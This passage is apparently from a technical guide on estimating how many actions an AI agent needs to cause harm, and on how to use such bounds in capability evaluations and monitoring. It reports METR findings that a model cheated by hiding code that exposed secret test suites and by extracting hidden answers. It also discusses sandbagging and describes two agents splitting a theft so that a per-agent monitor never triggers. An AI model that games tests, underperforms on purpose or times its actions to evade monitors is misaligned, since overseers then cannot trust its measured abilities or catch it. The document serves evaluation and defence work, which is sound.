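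The shortest route takes eight actions: log in to the file server, read the password, log in to the database server, copy the two lists (two actions), log back in to the workstation, and send the two lists (two actions). The relaxation leaves out the return to the workstation, so h+ is 7. h-add is 10 because it counts the two outward logins and reading the password once for each list.

The evaluator has two models to assess, a large one and a small one:

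| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Relaxed lower bound (h+) | 7 actions |
| h-add | 10 actions |
| Trained forecaster, large model | 25 actions |
| 20 full runs, large model, cap of 100 | 12 successes, median of 41 actions |
| 20 full runs, small model, cap of 100 | No successes |
| Milestones, small model, 20 attempts each | Password 4, lists copied 2, lists sent 10 |

The lower bound of seven actions is useless as a cap because no agent can finish that quickly. Suppose four of the large model's 20 runs succeeded by action 25, the forecast, and ten by action 41, the median. A cap at the forecast would then give a success rate of 20%, and a cap at the median would give 50%, compared with 60% for the full runs. If the last success came at action 93, even a cap of 100 may be too low, and the evaluator should try a few longer runs.

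To rank tasks, the evaluator could compare versions of this network with different numbers of lists. With m lists, n* = 2m + 4, h+ = 2m + 3 and h-add = 5m. All three put the versions in the same order, so the evaluator can use whichever takes the least compute. They would not help to compare this network with one that runs unfamiliar software, because they don't measure how familiar a task is to the agent. Similarly, changing the names in Blocksworld made a model fail more often without changing n*. A few full runs on low-ranked tasks would help to catch tasks that are harder for the agent than their estimates suggest.

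Suppose a security team reviews the agent's log at regular intervals and wants at least one review before any theft is complete. With a lower bound of 7, a review after every sixth action is enough. This holds for the large model, the small one and any future model limited to the same commands, because the bound depends only on the task. If the team relied on h-add and reviewed every ninth action, an agent on the eight-action route would finish before the first review. The median of 41 would be an even worse guide, because it describes one model that had to explore its environment.

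h-add can be above or below n*, so a finite value does not prove that harm needs a certain number of steps or that a model cannot cause it.

The lower bound doesn't show that the small model can't steal the lists, because a task that takes at least seven actions may be easy or extremely hard. The bound rules out success only if it is infinite or exceeds the number of actions the agent will ever get, and then it rules out success for every agent.

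The small model's 20 failures are weak evidence as well, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. Multiplying the milestone rates of 20%, 10% and 50% gives a success rate of 1%, and an agent with that rate would fail 20 times in a row in 82% of cases. If the small model keeps its progress after a failed attempt, it needs an average of 5 + 10 + 2 = 17 attempts to pass all three milestones. At 15 actions per attempt, that is about 255 actions, far more than the cap of 100. The evaluator can report that the small model did not steal the lists within 100 actions, but cannot conclude that it is unable to steal them.

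### When the agent takes a route the model leaves out

The bound of 7 depends on the list of commands. Suppose the database server also has a program that packs several files into one archive. The agent can then copy both lists with one command and send them with another, so the theft takes six actions. The security team's first review comes after the sixth action, too late to stop the theft. If last night's backup of both lists is on the file server, four actions are enough: log in, copy the backup, return, and send it.

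The calculation was correct both times, but the symbolic model didn't match the real network. Rechecking the proof would not reveal this mistake. The evaluator has to compare the model with the real system, and the agent's logs are a good place to start. Any logged command that matches no action in the model shows a gap in the model. A successful run shorter than the bound proves that the bound is wrong.

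Finding no successful run shorter than the bound proves much less than finding one. If none of 60 successful runs is shorter, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of this agent's successful runs would be shorter than the bound. A newer model may still find the archive program on its first attempt.

Restricting the agent is safer than trying to predict everything it could do. If the harness rejects every command outside a list of allowed commands, and the agent can't get around the harness, the list is guaranteed to include every command the agent can run. This guarantee applies only where the same restriction is in force, so it ends if the company later gives the agent an ordinary command line.

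The safeguard also has to count actions the same way as the bound. Two agents working together still need seven actions in total, but one could take four and the other three. A monitor that waits for six actions from a single agent would never check either.

### How the scoring of cheating changes the result

Agents find unintended routes in real tests too. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed parts of the secret test suite. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

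METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model's 50% time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

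All three figures come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 23 times the lowest. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the horizon, so it isn't a neutral compromise. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

How to count runs in which the model cheated depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. If the claim is that a model cannot do a task, counting cheating as failure is risky, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. The evaluator can close the loophole and run the task again. If the claim is that harm needs at least N steps, the shorter run counts if the shortcut would also exist outside the test, as a badly protected password might but a bug in the scoring program would not.

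METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

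An evaluator can't assume that cheating affects every model equally. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that cheating rates on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench benchmark were 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 75–78% for the Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so two laboratories could get different rates from the same model.

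Measurement has not become easier since June. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure, even though much longer and more open-ended tasks have been added (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

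### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, better tools or extra training. With weak elicitation, a model takes more steps than it needs or fails at tasks it could do. An example protocol that METR published in 2024 includes a test for weak elicitation based on whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the model's results on the test tasks. If another team could, the step counts reflect the evaluator's setup more than the model's ability.

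How much elicitation is enough depends on the decision. METR's protocol adjusts the measured score for improvements that could come after the decision. A company that plans to publish a model's weights has to consider what others could achieve by training it further, while a company that keeps the weights private has more control over further training.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could fail, give up early or add pointless steps to seem slow. A model would need some awareness of being tested to hide its abilities only in tests. METR did not report sandbagging by GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed that the model often reasoned about the test environment.

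Neither problem affects a sound lower bound, since h ≤ n* ≤ T holds whether or not the agent is trying. Successes also remain good evidence, because a model can't fake success on a strict test. But failures become hard to interpret, and a claim that a model can't do a task rests entirely on them.

More runs don't solve this. Suppose an evaluator's tests put a model's success rate at 1%, but there is a 5% chance that the model is hiding its ability and could really succeed 60% of the time. The overall chance of success is then

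0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 4%,

and about three quarters of it comes from the possibility of sandbagging. Even if a thousand more failed runs lowered the 1% to almost nothing, the total would still be 3% unless those runs also made sandbagging less likely. To lower it further, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as results after training the model to do its best on similar tasks.

### Task difficulty in published risk models

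Risk analysts rarely use step counts directly. They usually rank tasks by difficulty and consider the real-world implications of a model that can do the harder ones.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this for cyberattacks in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.
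3. Estimate these numbers for attackers without AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that are relevant to each number.
5. Ask experts how the numbers would change for attackers with AI.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation.

Steps 4 and 5 account for task difficulty. The researchers order a benchmark's tasks by how long the fastest human team needed, or have a language model rank them if nobody recorded the times. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts then assume it is the hardest task the AI can reliably solve (more than nine times out of ten) and estimate the chance that an attacker with this AI would complete a certain stage.

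This method then multiplies the chances along a route, as the milestone method does, but it can also combine several routes. If one route succeeds 20% of the time, a second, independent route with the same chance would raise the total to 36%. The method treats routes outside the model as impossible, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. Omitting a route therefore makes the estimated risk too low, just as omitting an action makes a lower bound on steps too high.

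The method also assumes that a model that solves one task can solve every easier one, which isn't always true of real models. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Ranking tasks by human time can't capture such differences unless the tasks agents fail more often also take people longer.

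Murray and colleagues tested one expert reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was paying attention, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right. They say that different methods can agree and still share a mistake, and they propose publishing predictions before experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI. They also expect that the chance of weak elicitation or sandbagging, if their model included it, would matter more than any other parameter, because either problem would make all the risk estimates too low at once.

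Irregular takes a different approach and gives each attack scenario a difficulty score. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* divides a scenario into steps, which are closer to milestones than to single actions. The scenario's authors score each step on five skills, such as reconnaissance, exploit development and staying hidden. They combine the skills into a step score, usually between 0 and 10, and then combine the n step scores s₁ to sₙ into a total:

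score = o/5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)).

Here o is a separate score for planning and coordinating the whole operation. Irregular's example is a ten-step attack modelled on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step, using stolen credentials to reach a second machine, scores 3.4, and coordination scores 4.2. The combined score is 5.4, which puts the attack within reach of an experienced security researcher.

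Because SOLVE+ uses a logarithm, extra steps add little to the score. Without the coordination term, one step at 3.0 gives 3.0, two such steps give 3.7 and ten give 5.3. By contrast, an agent with a 50% chance of success at each step would have only a 0.1% chance of completing ten in a row. A SOLVE+ score can't be converted into a success probability or a number of actions, and it depends on how the authors divide the scenario into steps.

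The scale measures difficulty for people, which Irregular considers better established than difficulty for models. Scoring is partly subjective, so the company uses written reference tables and has a second person review the scores. The scale leaves out ordinary software engineering and physical actions, such as getting close enough to a building to use its Wi-Fi. Irregular sets the scores before any AI attempts the scenario, so it can't adjust them to fit a model's results. An evaluator could use the scores to choose scenarios for full runs, after checking that models fail more often on the higher-scored ones.

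Irregular developed SOLVE+ for its own multi-stage tests. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* builds these tests from real incidents, using trees that record what each stage of an attack requires. Irregular argues that tests of single skills underestimate the risk from AI because they don't show how models combine those skills. But it also says that models often do well on single tasks and then fail to put them together. In those cases, single-task results would overestimate what the models can do. A full scenario can correct errors in both directions, although Irregular admits that its simulated networks can't fully reproduce real ones.

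### Testing a proxy before relying on it

METR said in its 2024 protocol that it would like cheaper tests whose relationship to full evaluations is approximately known, so that evaluators could save full evaluations for the most important decisions. The following procedure establishes that relationship for a step estimate, adapting the protocol's rules on held-out tasks, budgets and failed runs.

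1. **Choose first.** Before seeing any results, write down the decision, the definition of a step, the goal test, the proxy and the largest acceptable error.
2. **Split the tasks.** Use one group to improve the prompts and tools, and keep the other for the test. Both groups should contain the kinds of task that the decision concerns.
3. **Predict, then run.** Record the proxy's value for every held-out task, then make several full runs of each. METR recommends a token budget worth at least twice what a person would cost for the same work.
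4. **Read the failed runs.** Find out whether the agent lacked the ability, gave up, cheated or met a fault in the task or harness.
5. **Apply the test that fits the decision.** For a cap, count the successful runs it would have stopped. For a ranking, check the order within each kind of task. For a lower bound, look for any successful run that is shorter. For a claim of inability, calculate the highest success rate that the failures allow.
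6. **Continue or give up the claim.** If the confidence interval still includes the danger threshold, make more runs or treat the model as above the threshold. METR's protocol requires a correction for repeated checks, since each one is another chance to pass by luck.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how well a proxy tracks T. If the rank correlation is 0.6 on 20 held-out tasks, the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.8. With 100 tasks, the range is roughly 0.45 to 0.7. An evaluator with only 30 tasks may do better to run the agent on all of them than to use 20 to test a proxy for the other ten.

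The evaluator has to repeat the test for each new model, because the relationship between task length and success changes quickly. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. A rule set in March that predicted failure on these tasks would have been wrong almost half the time by October.

The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its task collection in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are far longer than those in OpenAI's and Google's data on real work. Those data cover different tasks with different standards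 of success, so they don't prove the benchmark figures wrong, but they are a good reason to include real work among the held-out tasks.

### Reporting checklist

A report that uses a step estimate in a safety decision should state:

- the decision, and which direction of error would be dangerous
- whether the number is n*, T for a named agent, or a budget with a stated success rate
- what counts as a step, and which test decides that the agent has reached the goal
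- the model version, harness, prompts and tools, and whether the agent knew its limit
- for a lower bound, the full list of actions, and how the evaluator looked for missing ones
- for a measured count, the number of runs, the cap, and how each unsuccessful run ended
- for a milestone result, where the starting states came from, and whether a failure costs the agent its progress
- how many runs involved cheating, and the result under each way of scoring them
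- how much effort went into elicitation, and what the evaluator did to detect sandbagging
- when the evaluator chose the proxy, and how it performed on held-out tasks with this model
- who supplied the evidence, and who could block publication
- which changes to the model, its tools or its environment would require a new test
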